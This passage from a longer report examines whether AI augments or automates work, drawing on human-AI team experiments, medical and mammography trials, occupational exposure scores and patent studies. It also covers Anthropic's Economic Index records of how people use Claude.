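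These studies predate current systems and mostly tested older, specialised AI. The same team repeated the work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature, read it and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so it does not show that the shortfall is growing. In exploratory analyses, pairs did better when person and machine handled different parts of a task, and AI helped people most where it already outperformed them.

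Other recent experiments had mostly similar results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even choosing the correct judgement every time could have added no more than 8.9 points. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) examines forecasts of new ventures' success. Averaging the forecasts of the best human expert and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model's forecasts alone, though the experts and models never worked together.

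*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) provides evidence against this view. People who scored 55.5% alone did better with GPT-4o than the model did by itself, and they improved even on questions it could not solve. The result shows that augmentation happens, but GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a sceptic would say that augmentation happens with weak models.

The design of the experiments may also understate what human–AI pairs can do. A re-analysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 results, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), noted that most of them gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Pairs did somewhat better when they got this feedback. At work, people often learn how a case turned out, and they have years to learn in which cases the machine fails.

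### Doctors with language models

Brynjolfsson and McAfee predicted in 2014 that a doctor working with IBM's Watson would do better than either alone. The closest test of this prediction used GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, with half of the physicians using the model. The median diagnostic score was 76% for physicians who had GPT-4 and 74% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained so little from the model because they asked it poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why.

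The prediction failed here, but the patient was imaginary, and the write-up already included the examination findings and the relevant facts. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had expected the doctor to contribute by examining the patient and deciding which facts mattered.

Doctors gained more from AI when deciding what to do next. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a second trial gave 92 physicians five cases about managing a patient's treatment. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, so a clinic that wanted this improvement would need more of its doctors' time.

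Trials with real patients are rarer. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the language model's help and 2.0% without it, a difference that could still be due to chance after adjustment. A different kind of tool reduced deaths in a trial of 15,965 hospital patients described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The software read heart traces and warned the doctor which patients were at high risk of dying, and deaths within 90 days fell from 4.3% to 3.6%. The software and the doctor did different jobs, whereas GPT-4 and the physicians had both been trying to make the same diagnosis.

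The case for keeping a doctor in charge depends on the doctor catching the machine's mistakes, and the evidence for that is discouraging. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which AI with a systematic bias lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and showing clinicians an explanation of its output gave them no significant protection. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 46 physicians assessed skin conditions with a model that, unknown to them, was wrong on some cases. The model made them more accurate, but it also led them to rely on its mistakes. When doctors can't tell that the machine is wrong, requiring their signature does more to satisfy the law than to help the patient.

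### Radiologists and the Swedish trial

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten, and ten years have now passed.

The best evidence on what AI does to radiologists' work comes from Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.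 Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference.

Interim results had shown 44% less reading work, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). That works out to about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, so nearly nine scans in ten had only one human reader. The AI system automated most of the second reader's job and augmented the first reader, so neither word alone describes it accurately. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show whether keeping the remaining radiologist gives better results than AI alone.

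Gommers said that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals, since a radiologist still has to read every scan. But screening programmes invite women on a fixed schedule, so cheaper reading brings few extra scans, and a programme that needed 100 readers would need 56. For now, a shortage of radiologists protects their jobs. The trial's lead author, Kristina Lång, gave staff shortages as a reason for adopting the system. Radiologists also have the many other tasks that Brynjolfsson listed in 2022, from advising colleagues to talking with patients. Hinton was therefore partly right about the software but wrong about the jobs, though the shortage that has absorbed the savings in reading time so far may not last.

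### The three human abilities in late 2026

The 2014 book expected people to keep an advantage in coming up with ideas, in recognising large patterns and in complex communication. The expectation about ideas has held up worst. Haldar asked whether a computer could ever propose an algorithm as elegant as Quicksort, a method of sorting lists. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply large whole numbers in fewer steps than the best previous methods, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The same month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

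Haldar advised people to stay ahead of automation by becoming programmers and doing the automating. Anthropic has since stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, so they still have jobs, but the work is different from what Haldar recommended.

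Humans have kept little more of an advantage in communication, at least in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. These results don't show that people want a machine to comfort them or negotiate for them, and the demand for human company does not depend on who is more skilled.

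Of the human advantages that Brynjolfsson and McAfee listed, large-frame pattern recognition has lasted best. GPT-4 beat the doctors on written cases, but a clinician still has to notice in person that a patient's skin tone looks odd. In the Kenyan clinics, a language model made no clear difference.

Brynjolfsson's 2026 list is shorter, and one item on it, evaluating the result, looks fragile. In the experiments on human-AI pairs, people who were worse than the AI at a task also tended to be worse at judging when the AI had made a mistake.

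### Scoring the pair

If the partnership is temporary, it would help to know when it ends in each kind of work. Most tests of AI can't show this because they test the model without a person. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposed "centaur evaluations", named after the mixed chess teams, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The main aim was to give developers a reason to build systems that help people. Haupt argued that by testing models only on human tasks "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily".

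Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains the design. An evaluation specifies who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the outcome. The score Y for model i is then

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where K is the computing budget, counted in tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), and L is minutes of human time. Setting L to zero gives the AI alone, and setting K to zero gives the person alone. The most informative quantity is the gain from one more minute of human time.

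Suppose a model scores 80 on reviewing a contract, a lawyer given an hour scores 70, and the two together score 88, so the lawyer adds 8 points to the model's score. If next year's model scores 91 both alone and with the lawyer, the lawyer's hour adds nothing to that task. Repeating the test every year would show when augmentation ends for each task. *Cyborg evals* proposes much the same for software. Such a test measures output, so it can't show how many lawyers clients would hire.

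Whether a person and a model together outperform the model alone depends largely on the choice of tasks. In *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), 45 people worked on programming problems. Models alone solved 0.67% of the problems, people alone 18.89% and the two together 31.11%. But the benchmark included only problems that the models of the day nearly always failed, so it shows that such problems exist and gives little evidence of how common they are.

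Being good at a task and being good at helping with it are also different skills. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven work tasks, having them either do the task themselves or write advice for a weaker model that did it. On five of the seven, the best performer was not the best adviser, and on three the weaker model did better without advice. The advice went to a model, so it is unknown whether people would respond the same way.

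*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) supports the same shift and answers the main objection, cost. It proposes keeping cheap tests of the model alone for early screening, using simulated people while a design is changing, and saving real participants for systems close to release. It acknowledges that simulated people show too little bias and fatigue. People who can work unaided are also becoming hard to find. According to *Cyborg evals*, 30 to 50% of software developers surveyed by the evaluation group METR said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Stanford's lab is still preparing its own evaluations.

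## Measuring the distinction from job descriptions and patents

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2014 book gave no way to tell, before wages changed, whether a machine would help workers or replace them. Economists have since tried to predict this from documents, mainly official job descriptions and patents. They can score every occupation in a country this way, including those where hardly anyone uses AI yet. But they do not observe anyone working with the machine, so they must assume what firms and customers will do, and different assumptions give different answers for the same job.

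### How much of a job could AI affect?

An *exposure* score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, whether by helping the worker or by replacing them. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) produced an early one in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?* They rated about 18,000 tasks from the O*NET database using a fixed list of questions about what makes a task suitable for machine learning. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but machine learning could do practically none of the occupations entirely. They concluded that firms would usually have to rearrange the tasks within jobs to get the benefit. The ratings describe the machine learning of 2018, when firms mostly had to train a separate system for each task.

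Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, started from abilities instead of tasks. They listed ten uses of AI, such as translating text, and 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech. Crowd workers rated how closely each use relates to each ability. Understanding speech scored 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition, for instance. The ten ratings add up to the ability's exposure, A, and an occupation's score is a weighted average over all 52 abilities:

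Exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

Here L measures how common the ability is in the occupation and I measures how important it is. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, point out that lawyers and telemarketers get similar scores. Both jobs consist largely of understanding and producing language, and the formula leaves out the consequences of mistakes and the length of training.

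Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built a widely used score for language models. They had people and the model GPT-4 judge whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for each task by at least half. A task is directly exposed if the model alone would do this. Other tasks qualify only after somebody builds software around the model, such as a program that searches a firm's own files. The score β gives these tasks half weight, because the software takes further investment:

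β = (directly exposed tasks + 0.5 × tasks exposed only with added software) / all tasks

If 8 of a job's 20 tasks are directly exposed and 6 more are exposed only with added software, β is (8 + 0.5 × 6) / 20 = 0.55.

A task counts as exposed if the model halves the time it takes, even if a person still does the other half, so the 55% is not the share of the job that AI can do. Suppose the 20 tasks take equally long and the time for each exposed task falls by exactly half. The model alone then saves 4 tasks' worth of time out of 20, or 20% of the working week, and the model with added software saves 35%. A worker who used that time for more of the same work would produce 25% more with the model alone and 54% more with the added software. As with the lawyers' contracts, whether this gain adds or removes jobs depends on demand, which β does not measure.

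Eloundou and her co-authors estimated that about 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected. Better-paid occupations were generally more exposed. The ratings are from 2023 and become outdated as developers build the missing software. If that software now existed for all six tasks in the example, β would be 0.70, even though the job had not changed.

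### Would people still be needed?

Pizzinelli and her colleagues at the IMF wanted to separate the lawyers from the telemarketers. They added a score, θ, for how likely AI is to support the people in an occupation instead of replacing them. It combines O*NET's data on working conditions and training in six parts:

- communication, meaning face-to-face talk and public speaking
- responsibility for results and for other people's health
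- physical conditions, such as outdoor work
- the seriousness and frequency of decisions, and the freedom to make them
- how little of the work is automated or tightly structured
- the length of education and training

Each part has a score of up to 100, and θ is the average of the six divided by 100. The adjusted measure is

Adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

where θ_min is 0.31, the lowest value, which belongs to hand cutters and trimmers. The highest is 0.78, for oral surgeons, and the median is 0.58. An occupation at the median therefore keeps 73% of its original exposure and an oral surgeon keeps 53%. A higher adjusted figure is supposed to mean a greater risk of replacement.

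After the adjustment, clerical jobs have the highest scores, while managers and professionals, including lawyers, look much safer. Highly exposed jobs with a low θ are spread evenly across the pay scale, but those with a high θ are concentrated at the top. Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) applied the measure worldwide in *Gen-AI* and estimated that almost 40% of global employment was exposed. In advanced economies the share was about 60%, and they expected about half of those jobs to benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, Cucio and Hennig (2025) found that about a third of workers in the Philippines were highly exposed, and that about 60% of that third were in occupations with high complementarity. That leaves roughly 13% of all Philippine workers in the group most at risk.

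These totals are less reliable than they appear. Pizzinelli and colleagues had warned that their scores rank occupations relative to one another and cannot support an estimate of how many workers are exposed. The researchers divide occupations into high and low at the median, so half of all occupations count as complementary however capable AI becomes.

The measure also depends on which job characteristics it includes. Pizzinelli and colleagues picked 11 of O*NET's 57 working conditions and acknowledge relying on their own judgement. They gave long training a high score because professions that already train people for years can add AI to the curriculum. This is plausible, but it partly assumes the conclusion, since educated workers are then rated as complements to AI because they are educated. The IMF economists also accept that θ may become less useful as people come to trust AI with serious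 decisions, and that workers who can't use AI may lose out even in an occupation that benefits.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, looked for the answer in the tasks themselves. For its 2023 index, researchers scored how easily AI could do each task, then worked out the average and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) for each occupation. They classified an occupation with a high average and a small spread as open to automation, because AI could do nearly all of it. One with a low average and a large spread had potential for augmentation, because AI could do some tasks well and others hardly at all. With invented scores for four tasks each, the rule works like this:

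| | Records clerk | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Task scores | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | drafting 0.8, research 0.7, negotiation 0.2, court 0.1 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Likely label | Automation | Augmentation |

The rule depends on the tasks AI does badly keeping the person in work. They may, but inventory clerks kept some tasks when computers arrived, and their pay fell because the remaining tasks were easy. A law firm could also split the job, employing a few people for court and hardly anyone for drafting.

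The ILO and Poland's National Research Institute revised the index in 2025, drawing on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments, according to Harrington's *What ILO’s Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. The revised index ranks exposed occupations on four levels. Párraga Pérez's (2025) *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* reports that about 25% of workers worldwide have some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest category. Exposure covers 34% of employment in rich countries and 11% in low-income ones, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*. The ILO concluded in *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* that AI would more likely transform jobs than replace them. That conclusion depends heavily on the 3.3% figure, which depends on where the researchers set the threshold for the top category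 and what AI could do when they scored the tasks.

The headline shares of 19%, 25%, 40% and 80% therefore measure different things. Eloundou's 80%, for example, counts US workers with at least a tenth of their tasks affected, while the ILO's 25% covers the whole world and leaves out jobs with minimal exposure.

### Matching patents to jobs

A patent describes what an invention does, so economists can check whether that function resembles something workers do or something they produce. In 2020, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain, Michael Webb took verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and compared them with descriptions of occupational tasks. This method can identify tasks that AI might take over, but it is not designed to find inventions that give people more to do.

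In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for both augmentation and automation. They use "augmentation" for inventions that make an occupation's output better, more varied or more useful, and so may create demand for new expertise. The term concerns what workers produce, not how they work with a tool. They use "automation" for inventions that can replace people's labor.

To describe what each occupation produces, they used the index of about 35,000 job titles that US Census Bureau staff use to classify people's answers about their work. To describe the tasks, they used the 1939 and 1977 editions of the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. They then measured how close in meaning every US utility patent issued from 1920 to 2018 was to each occupation, again by turning texts into numbers. In every decade they kept the closest 15% of matches and gave more weight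 to patents that other patents cited often.

A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails resembles the job title "Technician, fingernail", so it counts as augmentation for beauty workers. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat resembles the tasks of laundry workers, so it counts as automation for them. A single patent, for a method of storing confidential information, counts as augmentation for computer scientists and automation for billing clerks, which fits the argument that it matters whose tasks a machine takes over.

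The index also records new work, because Census staff add a title once it becomes distinct and common enough. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. Autor and his co-authors estimate that about 60% of US workers in 2018 held job titles that had entered since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. Brynjolfsson, in his story about Daedalus, described the 60% as people in new occupations, but many of the titles are specialities within old occupations, such as "Pediatric orthodontist". The figure is also approximate, because the Census Bureau does not publish the number of people under each title. The economists assumed that if half of an occupation's titles were new, half of its workers held them.

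### What each kind of patent did to employment

The two kinds of patent mostly affected the same occupations, with a correlation of 0.74 between 1980 and 2018, so Autor and colleagues had to separate their effects statistically. To rule out the possibility that growing occupations simply attract inventors, they used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier, since a breakthrough leads to many later inventions but its timing is hard to foresee.

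They found that 10% more augmentation patents raised an occupation's employment by 0.36% over a decade, while 10% more automation patents lowered it by 0.42%. Augmentation patents also led to new job titles, but automation patents had no clear effect on them. Pay rose by about 0.08% for each 10% increase in augmentation patents, after adjusting for changes in who held the jobs.

The effects changed over time. The table shows each period's estimate as the effect of a doubling in patents, so the differences are easier to see.

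| Change in employment per decade | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many augmentation patents | +3.6% | +1.9% |
| Twice as many automation patents | −1.9% | −3.5% |
| Both | +1.7% | −1.6% |

An occupation that attracted more of both kinds of invention would have grown in the earlier period and shrunk in the later one. However, the automation estimate for 1940–1980 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and Autor and his co-authors say their measures are too new to settle whether automation has sped up. The estimates also come from comparing occupations within the same industry, so they do not show the effect of either kind of patent on total employment.

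Even so, this is the best historical support for the forecast in *The Second Machine Age*. The economists sorted inventions by the wording of their patents, without looking at wages or employment, and demand for workers then moved in the direction Brynjolfsson and McAfee would have predicted. The result describes averages, and that wording is a rough guide to how people use an invention. The patent for a program that writes contracts resembles a description of a lawyer's tasks whether a law firm or a client buys the program. Patents also miss inventions that companies keep secret.

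Trade and demographics, as well as technology, affected how quickly new job titles appeared. They appeared more slowly in occupations that faced Chinese imports after 1990, and faster where changes in the age of the population raised demand. This demand helps explain new titles among practical nurses, waiters and housekeepers, whose work has seen few augmentation patents. In the 1940 census, people with new titles earned about 6% more than similar people with older titles in the same occupation, though they may have been more able in ways the census did not record.

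### Applying the method to AI

*New Frontiers* covers the years up to 2018. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) applies its method to AI patents, which can be hard to sort. For example, a patent for forecasting solar power counts as augmentation because it matched the job title of solar thermal installer, and as automation because it matched the task of running computer simulations of a solar system's performance.

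*AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) reports on 24,758 AI-related patents from the previous decade and finds that automation dominates. Patents that built on existing technology mostly matched predictable tasks that people do alone. More disruptive patents aimed at unpredictable mental tasks that people also do alone. Few patents of either kind concerned work that people do together. Acemoglu and his co-authors suspected a bias toward automation but had no authoritative estimate of it. The patent count is only indirect evidence for their suspicion, because it relies on the type of task to identify replacement and does not measure how much firms spend on each kind of AI.

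Marguerit (2025), in *Augmenting or Automating Labor?*, estimated AI's effects on US workers from 2015 to 2022. He measured AI development by programmers' activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website, and matched it to descriptions of occupations. He identified new work from successive updates of O*NET's job titles. To rule out that American labour markets were driving the technology, he used AI development in countries with few economic ties to the United States.

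Automating AI reduced new work, employment and wages in low-skilled occupations, while augmenting AI led to new work and higher wages in high-skilled ones. Marguerit concluded that AI may widen wage inequality, which agrees with the 2014 expectation that people with "the right education" would do well. But his data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so they mostly cover systems that classified and predicted, not ones that could draft a contract.

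A study of German workers by Winkler and two co-authors also found some wage losses among low-skilled workers and wage gains for high-skilled workers already in their jobs. It found that AI had reduced abstract work such as gathering information and increased process monitoring. So skilled workers' pay rose even though AI was taking over part of their previous work.

### Lawyers under each method

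Lawyers get a different verdict depending on the method.

| Method | Verdict on lawyers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | High exposure, close to telemarketers on Felten's score | A job's abilities or tasks determine how much AI affects it |
| IMF adjusted score | Exposed, but likely to benefit | Society will want a trained, responsible person |
| ILO's 2023 rule, with the invented scores | Augmentation | Tasks that AI does badly keep the person employed |
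| *New Frontiers* | Professionals, as a group, gained most from augmentation after 1980 | Patent wording shows who benefits, and AI will resemble earlier technology |

The IMF's more optimistic conclusion comes entirely from θ. If a lawyer and a telemarketer both have an exposure of 100, and their θ scores are 0.70 and 0.40, their adjusted scores are 61 and 91. Pizzinelli and colleagues justify lawyers' high θ partly with the example of a trial lawyer persuading a jury, but a lawyer who reviews documents all day gets the same score because θ is assigned by occupation. The high score is most justified where the law requires a lawyer, as it often does in court, and least justified where clients can manage without one.

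The ILO's rule depends on what AI can't yet do. If the invented score for negotiation rose from 0.2 to 0.7 and the one for court work from 0.1 to 0.6, the lawyer would have the same scores as the records clerk, and the lawyer's label would change to automation. Such a rise no longer seems far-fetched for negotiation, now that AI can be more persuasive than debate champions.

Of the four kinds of evidence, only the patent evidence is based on actual changes in employment, but it comes from a period when computers mostly could not do the expert part of a lawyer's work, which AI may be able to do.

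All four methods also give each occupation a single score, so a first-year associate and a partner get the same score, although AI may affect them as differently as it does junior and senior engineers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use β to rank occupations by exposure, but they split workers by age and use records of actual AI use to separate substitution from complementarity.

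## Measuring the distinction from records of AI use

Economists who rely on job descriptions and patents have to assume how people will use a machine. AI companies can see how people use their systems, because they have records of customers' requests. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published figures from such records in its Economic Index, which labels conversations with Claude as automation or augmentation.

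### From a conversation to a label

The method comes from the first report, by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI*. They sampled one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer application, in December 2024 and January 2025. They left out business accounts and the API, through which other software sends requests to Claude.

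Claude read the conversations through a system called Clio, which reports totals and hides individual conversations. Clio matched each conversation to one of the nearly 20,000 tasks in O*NET. That is too many for a model to compare with a conversation at once, so Clio first arranged the tasks in a tree, with broad kinds of work at the top. It then chose a branch at each level until it reached a single task. For example, Clio might sort a conversation about a crashing program into computing, then software development, then correcting errors in code.

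Researchers cannot tell a user's job from the task. Handa and colleagues note that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people planning their own meals.

A separate classifier assigned each conversation to one of five patterns.

| Pattern | Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over the task, with little back-and-forth | Put a technical document into another format |
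| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude does the task and the user passes back the results | Repair a script that keeps producing errors |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude refine something together | Draft a marketing strategy, then add concrete metrics |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user wants to understand something | Explain neural networks |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user does the work and Claude checks it | Check a database query the user wrote |

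The boundary between feedback loops and task iteration matters most, since it separates automation from augmentation and the user replies several times in both. The first report distinguished them by where the feedback came from. A developer who pastes in an error message is relaying what the computer did, while a marketer who asks for metrics is contributing an opinion. But Anthropic's June 2026 report illustrates the feedback loop with somebody who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which would be task iteration by the first report's examples. If the classifier's interpretation changed in the same way, some conversations changed groups even though nobody worked differently.

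Handa and colleagues checked the labels against human judgements and acknowledge that some noise remains, so a difference of two or three points between releases is weak evidence that behaviour changed.

### The shares, release by release

The first report classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), the data published with the second report that March, added tables by occupation and by task. The overall balance barely changed between those two reports but shifted more later. The table covers only Claude.ai.

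| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive pattern alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

These figures come from Anthropic's January 2026 report or are calculated from the changes it gives. The first row differs slightly from the original 57% and 43%, probably because the later series keeps a few unclassified conversations in the total. Anthropic thought the August rise reflected better models and users who had grown used to delegating. When the rise partly reversed in November, Anthropic said new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to stay involved.

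The time of year may also have contributed, since until 2026 each release relied on samples covering about a week. According to Anthropic's March 2026 report, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. School holidays could also make a week in August differ from a week in November. The same report found that augmentation had risen slightly again by February.

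API use looks very different. Anthropic's September 2025 report, the first to cover it, classified 77% of API traffic as automation. This is unsurprising, since a program that sends Claude 10,000 invoices overnight has nobody at the keyboard to iterate. Most API traffic was still automation in November 2025, but the share fell sharply by February 2026. Augmentation's share rose only slightly over the same period, so much of the difference was presumably classified as neither. More of the traffic also came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which splits one piece of work into many small requests. The fall is therefore poor evidence that businesses were putting people back into automated processes.

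Anthropic changed both whom it sampled and what it measured. The January 2026 report added five measures that Claude produces by answering questions about each transcript, including how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether it succeeded. In June 2026 Anthropic replaced the week-long samples with continuous daily sampling and added a classifier for what each conversation produced, such as an explanation, a report or a piece of code. It also began to combine ordinary chats with Cowork, a desktop product for longer tasks, in its reporting, and to report API use separately by month.

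The June report has no single split between augmentation and automation, so it can't be added to the table. Its new grouping would also make a comparison with Claude.ai alone doubtful. The report was still the latest release in mid-November, when Anthropic's public dashboard was dated June.

The June data show how much the product affects the way people work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. On a scale of autonomy from 1 to 5, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when producing the same kinds of output, and the rest from producing different things. Part of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.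 The same writer's work can therefore count as augmentation or automation depending on the product.

Experience with the tool seems to lead people to collaborate with it more. In February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and delegated less than newer users, contrary to Anthropic's earlier guess that experts would automate more. Their conversations were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjusting for the task, the model and the country. But Claude judged whether conversations succeeded, and the sample lacked people who had tried the tool and given up.

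### A developer's afternoon

Suppose a developer uses Claude.ai for three hours and has five conversations.

| Conversation | Minutes | Pattern | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a list of customers into another file format | 10 | Directive | Automation |
| Fix a failing program by pasting in one error after another | 100 | Feedback loop | Automation |
| Find out how databases handle two simultaneous changes | 10 | Learning | Augmentation |
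| Design a payment page together over several drafts | 50 | Task iteration | Augmentation |
| Check a query the developer has written | 10 | Validation | Augmentation |

Two of the five conversations count as automation, so the shares are 40% automation and 60% augmentation, close to those in the first report. The shares are almost reversed when measured in minutes, because the two automated conversations took 110 of the 180 minutes, or 61%. Neither measure reflects value, since ten minutes spent on a query that would have corrupted the accounts count as much as ten minutes on a file format.

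The next day the developer gives the failing program to Claude Code, which runs it, reads the errors and fixes it by itself. That work now goes through the API, which leaves four conversations in Claude.ai, one of them automated. The augmentation share there rises from 60% to 75%, even though the developer has delegated more than before.

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. The split between augmentation and automation can therefore stay stable in the consumer application while delegation grows substantially elsewhere.

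### From the label to the job

Automating one task can augment a worker's job as a whole. Once Claude repairs the program and converts the file, the developer has nearly two more hours to work on the payment page. If customers care about good design and few people can do it, those hours are worth more than the ones spent pasting in errors. Handa and colleagues similarly point out that automating simple tasks can extend what people do within work they still direct. But if a trainee's whole job is repairing failing programs, automating that task eliminates the job.

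The important question here is which tasks people hand over, as Autor and Thompson argued, and usage records can help answer it. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic considered what each occupation would look like without the tasks it had seen Claude doing. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. The exercise assumes that people stop doing a task once Claude can help with it, which is often untrue. Even so, it shows a difference between the two occupations that an automation share can't.

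In the opposite case, a team of six developers discusses every design decision with Claude and never delegates anything outright, so every conversation counts as augmentation. If each developer becomes 50% more productive but the company wants no more software than before, four developers can do the work of six. The company might cut two jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing the next two developers who leave.

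Interviews suggest that companies often adjust in this way. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Transcripts of AI use don't record jobs that a company decides not to advertise. Because the companies were all Claude customers, the interviews are weak evidence of how common the pattern is in the wider economy.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative as AI agents spread. They also followed the same employees over time and saw output rise as each person adopted new tools. Junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical knowledge. By August, the agents that staff worked with interactively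 ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked.

Many of those sessions could qualify as augmentation, and probably were for the people already employed, but someone seeking a first technical job might see them differently. The number of junior hires can also grow while their share falls if the company is expanding fast, and an AI developer is an unusual employer.

Anthropic sometimes draws stronger conclusions from collaboration than the evidence supports. In the June data, users doing tasks from the best-paid third of occupations took 1.53 times as many turns as those doing tasks from the lowest-paid third, and Claude also wrote more per turn. Anthropic suggested that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. But the team of six stayed involved too, so continued involvement does not rule out displacement.

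Its separate measure of labour market exposure takes a more careful view, giving automated use full weight and augmentative use half weight.

### What the survey adds

Anthropic started a monthly survey in April 2026 because usage data can't show how people experience changes at work. It invites a random sample of people with personal accounts at least two weeks old and asks about their tasks, their employer and their expectations. For the June report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 respondents to up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June, and calculated an automation share for each.

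People who delegated more to AI thought it could do more of their work, both now and in a year. They were more optimistic about AI's effect on all six aspects of work in the survey, especially pay and the chance of finding a new job. They were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. They reported learning from AI about as often as everyone else.

This finding complicates the view that a high automation share is a sign of a worker in danger. However, confident people with secure jobs may delegate more freely. The pattern held when Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude, a rough proxy for enthusiasm, but Anthropic could not rule out that optimists choose to delegate. Workers' hopes about next year's pay are also not evidence of what employers will offer.

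In an earlier set of interviews, however, reported in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), the users who described the biggest gains in speed worried more about displacement. Both results can be true, because a person may work much faster in constant conversation with Claude, or delegate a task that never took long. Together they suggest that the automation share is a poor substitute for asking people what AI has done to their work.

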